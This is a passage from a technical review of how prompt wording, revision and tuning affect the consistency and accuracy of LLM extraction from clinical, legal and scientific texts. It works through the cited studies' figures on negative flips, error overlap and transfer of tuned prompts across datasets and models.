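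Murin ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes between prompts may be run-to-run variation, which temperature zero does not eliminate. If that variation were as large as the 4.6 percent Cohen and colleagues found, it would account for a sizable share of the 12 percent that the large model changed between prompts, but a much smaller share of the small model's 26 to 32 percent.

### Whether people and models find the same fields hard

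If prompts disagree about a field because its categories are unclear, human annotators should struggle with it too. Knap and colleagues offer a partial test, because they measured agreement on the same drink-driving fields between two law students, between two runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, and between that model and two others. All the kappas below use the revised instructions:

| Field | Two annotators | Repeated runs | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.6 and gold standard |
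|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Type of road | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Type of vehicle | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Licence status | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Measuring method | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Reason for the check | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Refused testing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

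"Reason for the check" and "refused testing" have the two lowest kappas between annotators, between repeated runs, and between GPT-5.6 and GPT-5. When a driver was swerving, the annotators disagreed about whether the police stopped the car for a traffic violation or because they suspected drunk driving. The judgment may also not mention refusal, for instance when it only reports the results of a breath test.

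The pattern depends on which models are compared. Ranking the seven fields by human agreement gives a similar order to ranking them by agreement between GPT-5.6 and GPT-5 (rank correlation 0.86). With GPT-5 mini there is no such relationship (about −0.1). This may be because a weaker model also makes mistakes on fields that people find easy.

Human annotators can also disagree on fields where models largely agree. In a second set of 200 judgments, about driving despite a ban, the annotators had a kappa of only 0.35 on the type of vehicle, while GPT-5.6 agreed perfectly with itself and had kappas of 0.82 and 0.96 with two other models. Knap and colleagues found that the instructions had left a gap, and the annotators had handled partly anonymised sentences differently from one another, even when the vehicle was still named.

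In that set, human annotators agreed least on additional traffic violations, with a kappa of 0.10. It was the only field that could hold several values, so it worked like an open list. In 18 of the 21 mismatches, one annotator listed a violation that the other left out.

Knap and colleagues compared people and models without rewording the prompt. Their results support the idea that unclear fields cause disagreement, but do not show that rewording the prompt would cause disagreement about the same fields.

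### Small changes of wording and changes of criterion

Differences between two prompts' outputs are hard to interpret if the new wording also changes the criterion for choosing items. In *When Stability Fails*, three models had to pick the 20 most promising of 127 genes from a table of statistics. Under one prompt, they had to use both the size of each gene's effect and the strength of the statistical evidence. Under the other, they had to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. Each model ran each prompt ten times.

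Claude Opus 4.5 listed the same 20 genes for both prompts. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 of 20 genes (a Jaccard index of 0.74), and Gemini 3's shared three (0.08), about as many as two random selections of 20 from 127 would share. Run-to-run variation was too small to explain these differences.

The change of criterion may explain the low overlap better than sensitivity to wording, which is the paper's main explanation. A careful statistician might well choose different genes under the two criteria, so Gemini's change could be correct, and Claude's identical lists could mean that it did not apply the new criterion. Without the correct list for each criterion, the overlap does not show which model followed its instructions better.

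Çelebi and Penczynski separated changes in criteria from changes in wording more successfully. They turned three codebooks, the instructions that researchers write for human annotators, into prompts for four models. One task was to decide whether a chat message contained a promise, and the other two were to rate how many steps ahead a player was reasoning. Cutting the category definitions to one line and removing the background reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy on one of the reasoning tasks from 81 to 47 percent. Paraphrasing the full codebook by translating it into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point for every model when the prompt had no worked examples.

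This is good evidence that paraphrasing a detailed prompt has little effect on its average accuracy. It is weaker evidence that individual answers stay the same, because newly corrected labels and new mistakes can cancel out. Çelebi and Penczynski also scored only messages on which both human annotators had agreed. This makes the gold standard cleaner but removes the ambiguous messages, where wording is most likely to matter. The promise task probably had many of these, since the annotators' alpha was only 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements.

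The messages came from games with known rules, and the codebooks defined their categories in unusual detail. Murin's prompts were also long and ran on the same two GPT-5.4 models, yet the main reason for admission still changed on one note in eight with the large model. The difference probably comes partly from the 47 overlapping tags and partly from measuring changed answers instead of accuracy.

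Prompts written by different people vary more than paraphrases do. *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (2024), an early study of this, found that phrasing affected both the performance and the fairness of healthcare models, according to Alkaeed's summary in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026). Corso and colleagues later had ten experienced oncologists, eight trainees and eight medical students write their own prompts for seven fields in the lung cancer records. They concluded that clinical expertise made the results more consistent.

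Corso and colleagues also tested prompts in Italian and English. The better language depended on the field, so an average over all the fields would have hidden much of the difference. Without worked examples, the Llama model's accuracy on smoking history was 72 percent with an Italian prompt and 48 percent with an English one. For PD-L1, a protein doctors test for when choosing a treatment, the English prompt did better (92 percent against 76). Accuracy on tumour type and brain metastases did not differ significantly between the two languages.

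### How far people shift when their instructions change

Reworded instructions can affect human annotators too. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same ten versions of two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and each model answered 100 times. The researchers compared the distribution of labels with the distribution under the original wording using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

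The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, but most of the human figure is probably noise, so the gap doesn't show that people were more sensitive to wording. Two groups of ten people will differ by chance even with identical instructions. If 60 percent of the population would call a text offensive, one group might easily contain seven such people and the other five. On the offensiveness task, just changing a conjunction in the list of labels gave a divergence of 0.31 for people and only 0.03 to 0.10 for the models. The study did not include a second group with the original instructions, which would have measured the noise.

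How much the divergence varied between versions is more informative. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the particular change of wording mattered much more to the models. Some changes still had a statistically significant effect on people:

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels | Yes | Yes |
| Different order of labels | Yes | No |
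| Typing errors in labels | No | Yes |
| Added definitions | Yes | No |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Request to be careful | No | Yes |

Using different labels was the only change that clearly affected people in both tasks, and it also caused some of the largest shifts in the models. Li and colleagues conclude that people cope better than models with typing errors and reordered labels, although each change had a significant effect on people in one task. Some of the significant effects may not be real, because the test treats the texts as independent even though each person labelled 20 of them under the same instructions. A few unusually strict annotators in one group could therefore create a difference that looks like an effect of wording.

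Both tasks are subjective, and the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A drug dose stated in a letter leaves much less room for interpretation, so the extracted dose would probably vary less with the prompt's wording.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

High agreement between prompts shows that the answer depends little on their wording, but the answer can still be wrong. In the drink-driving judgments, two runs of GPT-5.6 had a kappa of 0.90 with each other on licence status, but the model's kappa with the gold standard was only 0.51. If a model consistently assumes that a licence is valid when the judgment doesn't mention it, and the annotators follow another rule, the model will repeat the same mistake in every run.

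Claude Opus 4.5 is a more extreme case. In *When Stability Fails*, it returned the same genes for both wordings, and its runs on an almost identical third prompt agreed perfectly with each other, but none of the genes it chose under that third prompt were in the reference list. Other answers are also defensible, because the list ranks genes by statistical evidence alone, while the prompt also mentions effect size. But on another ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, which is wrong under any ranking rule.

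Three prompts can also share a mistake. Murin compared the flag for acute kidney injury with hospital billing codes on 6,500 notes. In 103 notes, all three prompts gave "yes" although the hospital had not billed for the condition. In another 150, the hospital had billed for it but no prompt gave "yes". Billing codes can be wrong, and a doctor might leave a billed condition out of the discharge summary. Agreement among the prompts doesn't show which source was right, so someone would have to read those notes to find out.

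Disagreement between prompts limits their average accuracy. If each note has exactly one correct label, two prompts that give different labels cannot both be right. When they disagree on a share d of the notes, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. Murin's least consistent pair of prompts on the small model disagreed about the main reason for admission on 32 percent of notes, so their average accuracy was at most 84 percent. The large model's prompts disagreed on at most 12 percent, so their average accuracy could be as high as 94 percent, but this does not guarantee any minimum.

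Clearer instructions can also raise agreement among people without helping the model. After Knap and colleagues revised their instructions, the annotators' agreement on the reason for a police check rose from a kappa of 0.01 to 0.47, while GPT-5.6's accuracy on that field fell from 22 to 16 percent.

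## Why a revised prompt makes new errors

People usually revise a prompt by reading its mistakes and adding instructions to prevent them. The score often goes up, but the revised prompt may lose items that the old one got right and make mistakes that the old one didn't. Suppose a gold standard has 100 items, and an evaluator compares the two prompts' outputs item by item:

| | Old prompt | Revised prompt | Shared | Lost or removed | Gained or added |
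|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 60 | 64 | 52 | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong items | 30 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 19 |

The revised prompt raises F1 from 0.63 to 0.67. This small gain is the net result of 33 improvements (12 correct items gained and 21 errors removed) and 27 setbacks (8 correct items lost and 19 errors added). The revised prompt makes 28 errors in total, and someone who had studied every error from the old prompt would have seen fewer than a third of these 28.

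The gain is also weak evidence that the revised prompt is better. If each of the 60 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, the difference between improvements and setbacks would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 8. A difference of 6 could therefore easily arise by chance. Items in the same document tend to change together, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

A negative flip is a case that was right before an update and wrong after it. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) credit work on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues (2021) for the distinction between avoiding negative flips and reducing overall error. All 27 setbacks in the ledger are negative flips, if we count wrong items that the new prompt extracted and the old one had correctly left out.

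Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many new errors a revised prompt makes. If accuracy on the same cases goes from a to b, the share of cases that go from right to wrong, called negative flips, can be as high as a or 1 − b, whichever is smaller. Cohen and colleagues got a small net gain by adding guidelines to their prompt for code files, but about 30 of the 253 test files had wrong labels afterwards, and any or all of those could have been right before. Groza and colleagues remark that later prompts missed codes that earlier ones had found.

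### Edits that reach beyond their target

A new instruction applies to every document, although its author usually has only a few errors in mind. Hein, Christie and colleagues developed prompts for pathology reports on kidney tumours (*Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models*, 2025). When they instructed the model to focus on the current specimen and not on past medical history, it ignored history that it needed. For example, a pathologist may describe a tumour as "consistent with known renal cell carcinoma" and name the type of carcinoma only in a note about the patient's history. The team called this "malicious compliance", though *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar* (2025), Hein's essay about the project, attributes the error to an underspecified instruction.

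The team replaced the instruction with one that lets the model use a known tumour type if the report calls the specimen consistent with it and the type still fits. This did not fully solve the problem. When the team ran the finished prompts on 2,297 reports, the model missed 32 cases of clear cell carcinoma, 28 of them because it underused the history. It also wrongly reported metastatic cancer in 14 cases, six because it misinterpreted the history.

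Automatic optimizers, which use a language model to rewrite the prompt, can also work only from errors. The optimizer in *Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a study of event extraction, gives the rewriting model only a batch of incorrectly answered examples at each step. *DELM* (2025), a toolkit for data extraction, has the model add rules based on misclassified examples without changing or removing the existing text. But keeping that text does not guarantee the same results, because every token of the answer depends on the whole prompt.

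Some optimizers also account for what the current prompt gets right. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tells the rewriting model to preserve answers that are already correct, and *SAGE* (2026) has a model check correctly answered cases and look for cases where a proposed fix might hurt. The rewriting model can only predict these effects, so someone still has to run the new prompt and compare its results with the old prompt's.

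Narrowing a category often removes correct items along with wrong ones, and this can raise F1. F1 equals 2 × correct/(returned + gold), so removing items raises it whenever the share of correct items among them is below half the current F1. For the old prompt in the ledger, half of F1 is 0.32, so an edit that removed ten items would raise the score slightly even if three of them were correct. Broader wording raises F1 when the share of correct items among those it adds is above the same threshold, so adding three correct items and six wrong ones would also raise the score. An optimizer that maximises F1 may accept either edit, even if a hospital would not.

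Fixing one field can also affect others. When Knap and colleagues revised their instructions for drink-driving judgments, GPT-5.6's overall accuracy on categories rose from 52 to 70 percent, and its accuracy on the substance the driver had used rose from 40 to 92 percent. The model also located the supporting passage more accurately for 14 of the 16 fields in both versions. The two exceptions were the reason for the police check and the details of the place, for which accuracy fell from 16 to 11 percent. The revision had added a separate field for geographical details, and the model may have put some passages there instead of in the older field. The comparison is imperfect because the gold standard changed along with the instructions.

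### Why errors overlap less than correct items

In the ledger, the Jaccard index is 52/72 = 0.72 for correct items and 9/49 = 0.18 for errors. A gap like this can arise even if both prompts have trouble with the same passages, because a passage usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones.

Suppose two prompts extract the same phrase and each assigns it a code. If both codes are right, they must match. If both are wrong, they match only if the prompts led to the same wrong code. Let qᵢ be the probability that a wrong answer is option i, and assume that it is the same for both prompts and that their choices are independent. The chance of a match is then

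s = q₁² + q₂² + … + qₖ²

With four equally likely wrong codes, s is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one wrong code has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, s is 0.52.

Suppose both prompts fail on the same 20 of 100 phrases, and each phrase has four equally likely wrong codes. The prompts would share about five of 35 distinct errors, a Jaccard index of 0.14, while their correct codes would overlap perfectly. Low overlap among errors therefore does not show that two prompts fail on different parts of the text. In this example, comparing the phrases they got wrong, as well as the codes, would show that they fail on the same ones.

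A yes/no field has only one wrong answer for each document, so two prompts that both get a document wrong must make the same error. Prompts that fail on the same documents should therefore share more errors in such fields than in a task with thousands of possible codes.

In open lists, a prompt can also produce items that don't belong, such as a relative's illness or a diagnosis the doctors ruled out. Many of these are probably borderline, whereas correct items more often have clear support in the text and so stay on the list. This would help explain why even repeated runs of the same prompt in the phenotype study shared far fewer errors than correct codes.

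### Errors that survive rewording

When one wrong answer is much more likely than the others, s approaches 1 and the same error can appear under almost any wording. In the phenotype study, GPT-4's errors under its two most similar prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.47, or a Dice coefficient of 0.64. If both prompts had failed on the same phrases, with four possible wrong codes for each, one of those codes would need a probability of about 0.79 to produce that much overlap. One such error is the model's tendency to code "Neurofibromatosis type 2" as "Cerebral hamartoma". Overlap between prompts can also be high in other tasks, as in the triple extraction study covered in the next section.

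Hein and colleagues had similar trouble with five reports on samples from other hospitals. These reports named the specimen for some laboratory tests but not others. The model kept copying the unassigned results to every specimen with the same tumour type, even after the team added more worked examples to the prompts. The model also often failed to change "diffusely" to the standard term "diffuse", which accounted for 15 of the 28 purely formatting errors in the last round. The team suspects this happens because the model splits "diffusely" into different tokens depending on the character before it, but they did not test that explanation.

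Other errors persist because nobody has decided what the right answer is. Some reports described the protein BAP-1 as both "positive" and "intact", and either label was defensible until the team chose one. Rewording the prompt would help only if the new wording specified which label to use.

### Six rounds of revision on kidney-tumour reports

Hein and colleagues show that revision can work well when people examine the errors closely. They wrote prompts to extract each report's diagnosis, each specimen's tumour type, procedure and anatomical site, and the results of more than 30 laboratory tests, mostly stains that reveal particular proteins. They developed the prompts on 152 reports, using GPT-4o at temperature zero.

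In each round, a program compared the model's output with the gold standard, and people reviewed every mismatch. They attributed each one to the model, the annotators, or the schema. A mismatch was a schema issue if the instructions were so vague that both answers followed them. For errors by the model or the annotators, reviewers also recorded whether the difference was major or minor for the planned research. Finally, they noted the context, such as a patient's history or an unclear link between a test and a specimen.

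This classification helped the team decide what to change:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The model labelled a "peripancreatic mass" as pancreas | Explain that the term means a mass in the tissue around the pancreas |
| The model copied a test result to several specimens when the report named none | Add an example that assigns such results to a placeholder specimen, "X" |
| The list of possible stain results became too long to use | Use separate vocabularies for status, intensity, extent and pattern |
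| A report called BAP-1 both "positive" and "intact" | Prefer "intact" |

After six rounds, the model made 14 major errors on 1,413 items, or about 1 percent. 84 percent of the items matched the gold standard exactly, and most of the remaining differences were minor. An exact-match score would have counted a harmless difference in punctuation the same as a reversed test result.

Between the fourth and fifth rounds, exact matches on laboratory tests fell from 509 to 465, while matches on all other items rose from 697 to 732. In the sixth round, the counts were 489 and 739. The team also updated the gold standard between rounds, which may explain some of the fall, so the drop does not prove that the fifth version of the prompts was worse for extracting test results.

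The 1 percent figure is probably too low for new reports. The team created the gold standard by correcting the model's first output, then revised it alongside the prompts, using the same 152 reports throughout. The larger test is better evidence because its 2,297 reports already had structured entries to compare against. Average F1 was 0.99 for six tumour types and 0.97 for metastatic cancer. But these fields are simpler than the detailed stain results. The team also ran only the finished prompts, so the test does not show how much the six rounds contributed.

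### An automatic revision loop

Murin automated the revision of prompt C, the questionnaire, after its answers repeatedly differed from those of prompts A and B in the same ways. For example, C might give "no" for cognitive impairment where the others gave "not documented". A program grouped these disagreements into clusters, sent the larger GPT-5.4 model the current prompt and examples from one cluster, and asked it to fix the problem. The program accepted the revision only if the output still had all the required fields, with the same names and permitted values. It then ran the new prompt on the same 150 notes and counted the disagreements again.

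Two rounds of revision reduced the targeted disagreements by 86 percent, from 547 to 75. Median kappa across the three prompts was 0.70 both on the notes used in those rounds and on 150 notes that Murin had set aside, so the revised prompt did not seem to be fitted only to the first set. Median kappa was 0.65 on a later sample of 5,000 notes.

However, the count covers only the disagreements that the loop was meant to remove. The acceptance rules checked the structure of the output, so a revision could still pass if it changed values that all three prompts had agreed on. With the small model, prompt C also remained the least consistent of the three on the main reason for admission.

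The loop also measured agreement with the other prompts, without a gold standard. If A and B shared a mistake that C avoided, the loop could make C repeat it and count the change as an improvement.

### Requirements that the score leaves out

Han and Kim tested whether automatic optimizers break instructions that do not count towards the score. One of their tasks required output much like an extractor's, although they did not study extraction itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer questions from several paragraphs and return a JSON object containing a short answer and the titles of the supporting paragraphs. If the paragraphs did not contain the answer, it had to say so. Three optimizers rewrote the prompt to increase the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, which was the only thing scored.

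That share rose from 19 percent to between 41 and 54 percent, depending on the optimizer. At the same time, citations became invalid much more often. Han and Kim counted the outputs that a revision broke, subtracted those it repaired, and found a net loss of 11 to 42 percent of all test items.

Nearly all of this apparent trade-off between accurate answers and valid citations came from a limit on output length. The new prompts led the model to write its reasoning before the JSON object. With a 200-token limit, between 14 and 47 percent of the responses ended before the object appeared, and under the scoring rules each of these responses broke every requirement on the object's content. Of 1,110 newly broken citations, 1,092 were in such responses. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every response contained a readable object, the net loss on citations disappeared, and the answers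 became even more accurate.

Reading the revised prompts would probably not have revealed the problem, because in the two question-answering tasks they still contained the key phrase of each requirement in 61 of 63 cases. The citation check mainly tested whether the cited titles existed in the input, so the study can't show whether the model cited the right paragraphs.

Rejecting every prompt with a net loss on any requirement in a validation set did not work well either. When Han and Kim tried this rule with the 200-token limit, it rejected all 21 optimized candidates on this task, and the entire gain in accuracy was lost. In three of the nine runs, even the original prompt failed when they retested it, because one or two outputs had changed. A rule for accepting revisions needs to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

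### Comparing each version with the last

A team can catch many of these problems by keeping every earlier output and comparing it item by item with the new one. Hein and colleagues saved a numbered version of the schema, prompts, outputs and gold standard after each round. The exact model version and output limit are also worth recording, since changing either can alter the results. The tutorial *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health* recommends documenting every refinement and testing it only on development documents, never on the final evaluation set.

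After editing the prompt, the team runs the new version on the same documents and sorts the changes into the ledger's four groups. If the gold standard has changed, the team should rescore the saved outputs to compare both prompts against the same reference answers. It should also rerun the old prompt. If 50 items change in that rerun, most of the 60 changes in the ledger may not be due to the edit.

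The lost correct items and added errors deserve the closest reading, because reviewing the old prompt's mistakes could not have revealed them. The ledger contains only 27 such changes, far fewer than the 92 items in the new output. If one of the eight lost items is a penicillin allergy, the team may reasonably reject the revision despite its higher F1.

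## Why a prompt tuned on one dataset may fail on another

A prompt can score well on the documents a team used to tune it and worse on the documents it was meant for. Part of the original score may have been luck, the new documents may be longer or written differently, or their annotators may have followed different rules. Tuning on more documents reduces the effect of luck, but if they all come from one hospital, for example, the team still won't learn from them how another hospital writes or annotates its documents.

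### Luck in picking the best prompt

A prompt chosen for its high score on one dataset may score lower on another because the first score was partly luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 50 annotated documents and keeps the one with the highest average score. All 20 are equally good, with a true average of 0.70, and each prompt's score varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average over 50 documents then has a standard error of 0.25/√50, or about 0.035. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen prompt's score will be about 0.066 too high on average. Its expected score on new documents is still 0.70, and the team may wrongly attribute the drop to something about those documents.

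The 0.066 figure assumes that the prompts' scores are independent, which they rarely are. A long, badly typed letter lowers every prompt's score, and an equal drop for all of them doesn't change which one wins. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of r across documents, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, it falls by half, to 0.033. Using 200 documents instead of 50 also halves it. Trying more prompts raises it slowly, to 0.089 for 100 independent prompts. If some prompts are in fact better than others, part of the winner's lead is real.

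A possible example comes from a related task, deciding whether two software documents are linked, for instance because a design element fulfils a requirement. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) developed a prompt for GPT-4o mini on one part of a dataset about a NASA instrument. They scored prompts mainly by F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The chosen prompt scored 0.70 on the part they used to choose it and 0.57 on the part they had set aside. Choosing the prompt by its score on the first part probably contributed to the drop, but the dataset has only 45 true links, with about nine in the first part and 18 in the second. A single link changes recall on the first part by 0.11, so the second part may just have been harder.

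Alturayeif and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing worked examples for the prompt, with two, four or six examples each, this time on the test part itself. The best of the 12 combinations used two examples that were as different from each other as possible. It scored 0.68, 0.11 more than the same prompt without examples, while four or six examples chosen in the same way scored only 0.54. On three other datasets, the winning combination changed F2 by +0.04, −0.06 and +0.07 compared with no examples, an average of about 0.02. Much of the original 0.11 gain was therefore probably luck or specific to that dataset. A significance test had favoured the winner, but it used repeated runs over the same document pairs, so it could not show whether the result depended on those pairs.

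### Longer texts and longer lists

In the phenotype study, the abstracts average about 500 characters and the examination entries only 56. For GPT-3.5, the best prompts on one corpus were among the worst on the other. This table covers the six prompts that did not include a list of codes:

| Prompt | Codes returned per abstract | Codes returned per examination entry | F1, abstracts | F1, examinations |
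|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 2.2 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gold standard | 12.2 | 1.7 | | |

The rank correlation between the two F1 columns is about −0.7, where −1 would mean a complete reversal. The number of codes each prompt returned may explain this. Prompts 3 and 4, which ask for ontology terms or concepts by name, returned more than twice as many codes as the gold standard on abstracts, and only 12 percent of them were correct. On the short examination entries, they returned about the right number, and precision rose to 26 or 27 percent. Prompts 1 and 2 returned too few codes on both corpora, but the shortage was worse on the examinations, where recall was 12 and 5 percent.

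With GPT-4, the ranking of prompts was mostly the same on both corpora (a correlation of about 0.6), largely because Prompts 5 and 6, which split the work into two calls, came last on both. The other four scored within 0.04 of one another on each corpus, so their order means little. Someone who chose Prompt 1 because it did best on abstracts and then used it on examination notes would have scored 0.10 lower in F1 than with the best prompt for those notes with GPT-3.5 (0.19 instead of 0.29), but only 0.02 lower with GPT-4 (0.45 instead of 0.47).

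Six prompts are too few to establish a general pattern. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance roughly one time in six. The examination scores for Prompts 5 and 6 are also doubtful, although leaving them out barely changes the GPT-3.5 figure. Different people annotated the two corpora, so the reversal could partly reflect differences in their annotation rules rather than in text length.

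In *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction*, a study by IBM researchers, Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) tested how input length affects extraction. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract triples using a list of allowed relations. With a basic prompt and one short text at a time, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.59. They then joined each text to similar ones from the same dataset. When the input was five times as long, recall fell to 0.50, and at ten times it fell to 0.43, while precision rose slightly to 0.70. The prompt and the annotations were the same throughout, so the model missed more because it had more text to read and more facts to find. With GPT-3.5, by contrast, two of the prompts had produced many wrong codes on longer texts, so it is hard to predict how a prompt will fail on longer documents.

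The schema can also grow. When Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues raised the number of allowed relations from 100 to 800, the basic prompt's F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.41. Optimized prompts did better at every size, and their lead over the basic prompt grew from 0.10 to 0.17.

### Rules that a prompt absorbs

Tuning also fits a prompt to the habits of one group of annotators. Hu and colleagues' rule that consultations do not count as tests suited their annotators. At a hospital whose guideline does count them, the same rule would make the model miss correct items, even if the reports were written the same way. Worked examples also convey such rules, often without anyone having stated them. If no example extracts a relative's illness, the model may infer that it should leave out relatives' illnesses.

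In the extreme case, a prompt lists the possible answers. Prompt 7 in the phenotype study listed exactly the 358 codes in the gold standard, and GPT-4's F1 of 0.75 on the examinations depended on that list. Such a list is not available for notes that have not been annotated.

Groza and colleagues tested how much the list mattered by replacing it:

| List given to GPT-4 | F1, examinations | F1, abstracts |
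|---|---|---|
| Codes from the same corpus's gold standard | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 1,165 randomly chosen codes | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Codes from the other corpus's gold standard | 0.24 | not tested |
| No list (best of Prompts 1 to 6) | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The model did much worse with the list from the abstracts than with no list. Precision on the examinations fell to 0.25, which suggests that the model often assigned findings listed codes that did not fit, in addition to missing findings whose codes were not listed.

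Results with the random list show that the model kept closely to the codes it was given. The list contained 45 percent of the codes in the examination corpus and about 30 percent of those in the abstracts, and recall was 0.42 and 0.29 respectively. Groza and colleagues call these results encouraging for work in a narrow medical field, where a suitable list might be short enough to fit in a prompt. But the random list was hardly better than no list, even though they had matched its mix of body systems to the two corpora.

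### Optimizing on one dataset and testing on another

Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues tested whether a prompt optimized on one dataset works on another. They used an optimizer from DSPy, a toolkit for building prompts automatically. The optimizer has a language model summarise the training data and propose instructions, collects candidate worked examples from the same data, and searches for the combination of instructions and examples that scores best on a validation set. Both the wording and the examples in the finished prompt therefore come from one dataset.

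The two datasets have very different gold standards. For SynthIE, a language model wrote texts to express given sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database, so the gold standard should include most of what each text says. For REBEL, the opening sections of existing Wikipedia articles were automatically matched to facts in Wikidata, so the gold standard omits any fact that the text states but Wikidata lacks. Extracting such a fact lowers a model's precision even though the text supports it.

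Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 for triples. In the rows marked "with entities", the model also had to list the entities and relations before the triples.

| Test data | Basic prompt | Optimized on the same dataset | Optimized on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthIE, triples only | 0.69, 0.60, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.72 | 0.73, 0.52, 0.59 |
| SynthIE, with entities | 0.68, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.58, 0.63 |
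| REBEL, triples only | 0.24, 0.29, 0.23 | 0.37, 0.35, 0.33 | 0.22, 0.37, 0.25 |
| REBEL, with entities | 0.26, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.34, 0.42, 0.35 | 0.24, 0.35, 0.26 |

Optimizing the prompt on the test dataset's own training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, while optimizing it on the other dataset raised F1 by 0.01 or 0.02 in three settings and lowered it by 0.04 in the fourth. The gains of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise, because the study reports F1 scores of both 0.72 and 0.70 for what appears to be the same optimized setup. The gap between optimizing on the same dataset and optimizing on the other one is too large and too consistent to dismiss as noise.

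Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues suggest that examples and summaries from another dataset bias the prompt. On SynthIE, prompts tuned on REBEL were more precise than the basic prompt but found no more triples, and in one setting they found fewer. On REBEL, prompts tuned on SynthIE found more triples but were slightly less precise. These results are consistent with REBEL's incomplete gold standard biasing the prompt toward cautious extraction and SynthIE's fuller one biasing it toward freer extraction. But the datasets' texts also differ, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. It also does not show whether the instructions or the examples were responsible.

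Such a preference may be impossible to see by reading the prompt. When the researchers optimized for precision instead of F1, precision rose from 0.72 to 0.75 and recall fell from 0.70 to 0.66. They found no notable difference between the instructions the optimizer had written for each goal.

### High overlap within one dataset

Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues compared six styles of prompt on a single dataset, SynthIE, and found that they succeeded and failed on largely the same material. Some prompts asked for triples directly, some had the model reason first, and some had it criticise and correct its own first answer. Optimization raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.16 for all six styles, bringing their scores to between 0.69 and 0.73.

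They then looked at which relation types, such as "member of" or "father", each prompt always got right or always got wrong. The direct prompt and the reasoning prompt that returned only triples overlapped on 95 percent of fully correct types (423 of 444) and 88 percent of fully incorrect ones (128 of 145). This seems to contradict the phenotype study, where prompts shared far fewer errors than correct codes.

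The two studies counted different things. In the IBM study, a relation type is "fully incorrect" if the model found none of its gold triples, so the 88 percent measures what both prompts missed. It doesn't cover the wrong triples they returned, which may have been quite different. The closest match in the phenotype study is therefore missed codes, where overlap was also high (86.6 percent across five runs of one prompt). Scoring by relation type can also hide differences, because two prompts could each find a different half of the "father" triples and get the same score for that type. The IBM result is good evidence that some relations are hard for this model whichever prompt is used, but it doesn't show that different prompts return the same wrong items.

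### A prompt that carried over

Alturayeif and colleagues found no benefit from retuning their prompt on a new dataset. They matched use cases (descriptions of what a user does with a system) to test cases in a healthcare project, using both the prompt they had developed on the NASA data and a new one developed on the healthcare data. Both prompts had an F2 of 0.83. The reused prompt had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.93, while the new one had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.92.

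But they reused the prompt as a template, with gaps for the field, the two kinds of document and the relation between them. For the NASA data, the question was whether a design element fulfils a requirement, and for the healthcare data it was whether a test case tests a use case. They therefore rewrote the dataset-specific part by hand and kept a general frame in which the model is told that it is an expert and must answer yes or no. The template as printed also leaves out "directly", a word that had raised precision on the NASA data from 0.38 to 0.49. The reused prompt scored 0.83 with two worked examples from the healthcare project and 0.79 without them.

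The result still suggests that a team can keep the frame of a good prompt and replace the definitions and examples, at least for a yes/no question as clear as whether one document tests another. However, it comes from a single comparison on about 25 true links, and the authors call it preliminary. The IBM prompts had to cover much more, because they had to reproduce the conventions behind hundreds of relation types.

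### Moving a prompt to another model

A tuned prompt can also work less well with a different model, even on the same documents. In the IBM study, a prompt optimized with Llama 3.3 worked at least as well for five other models as each model's own prompt. In the only test of the reverse, Llama's F1 was 0.68 with a prompt from the smaller Phi-4, compared with 0.72 with its own.

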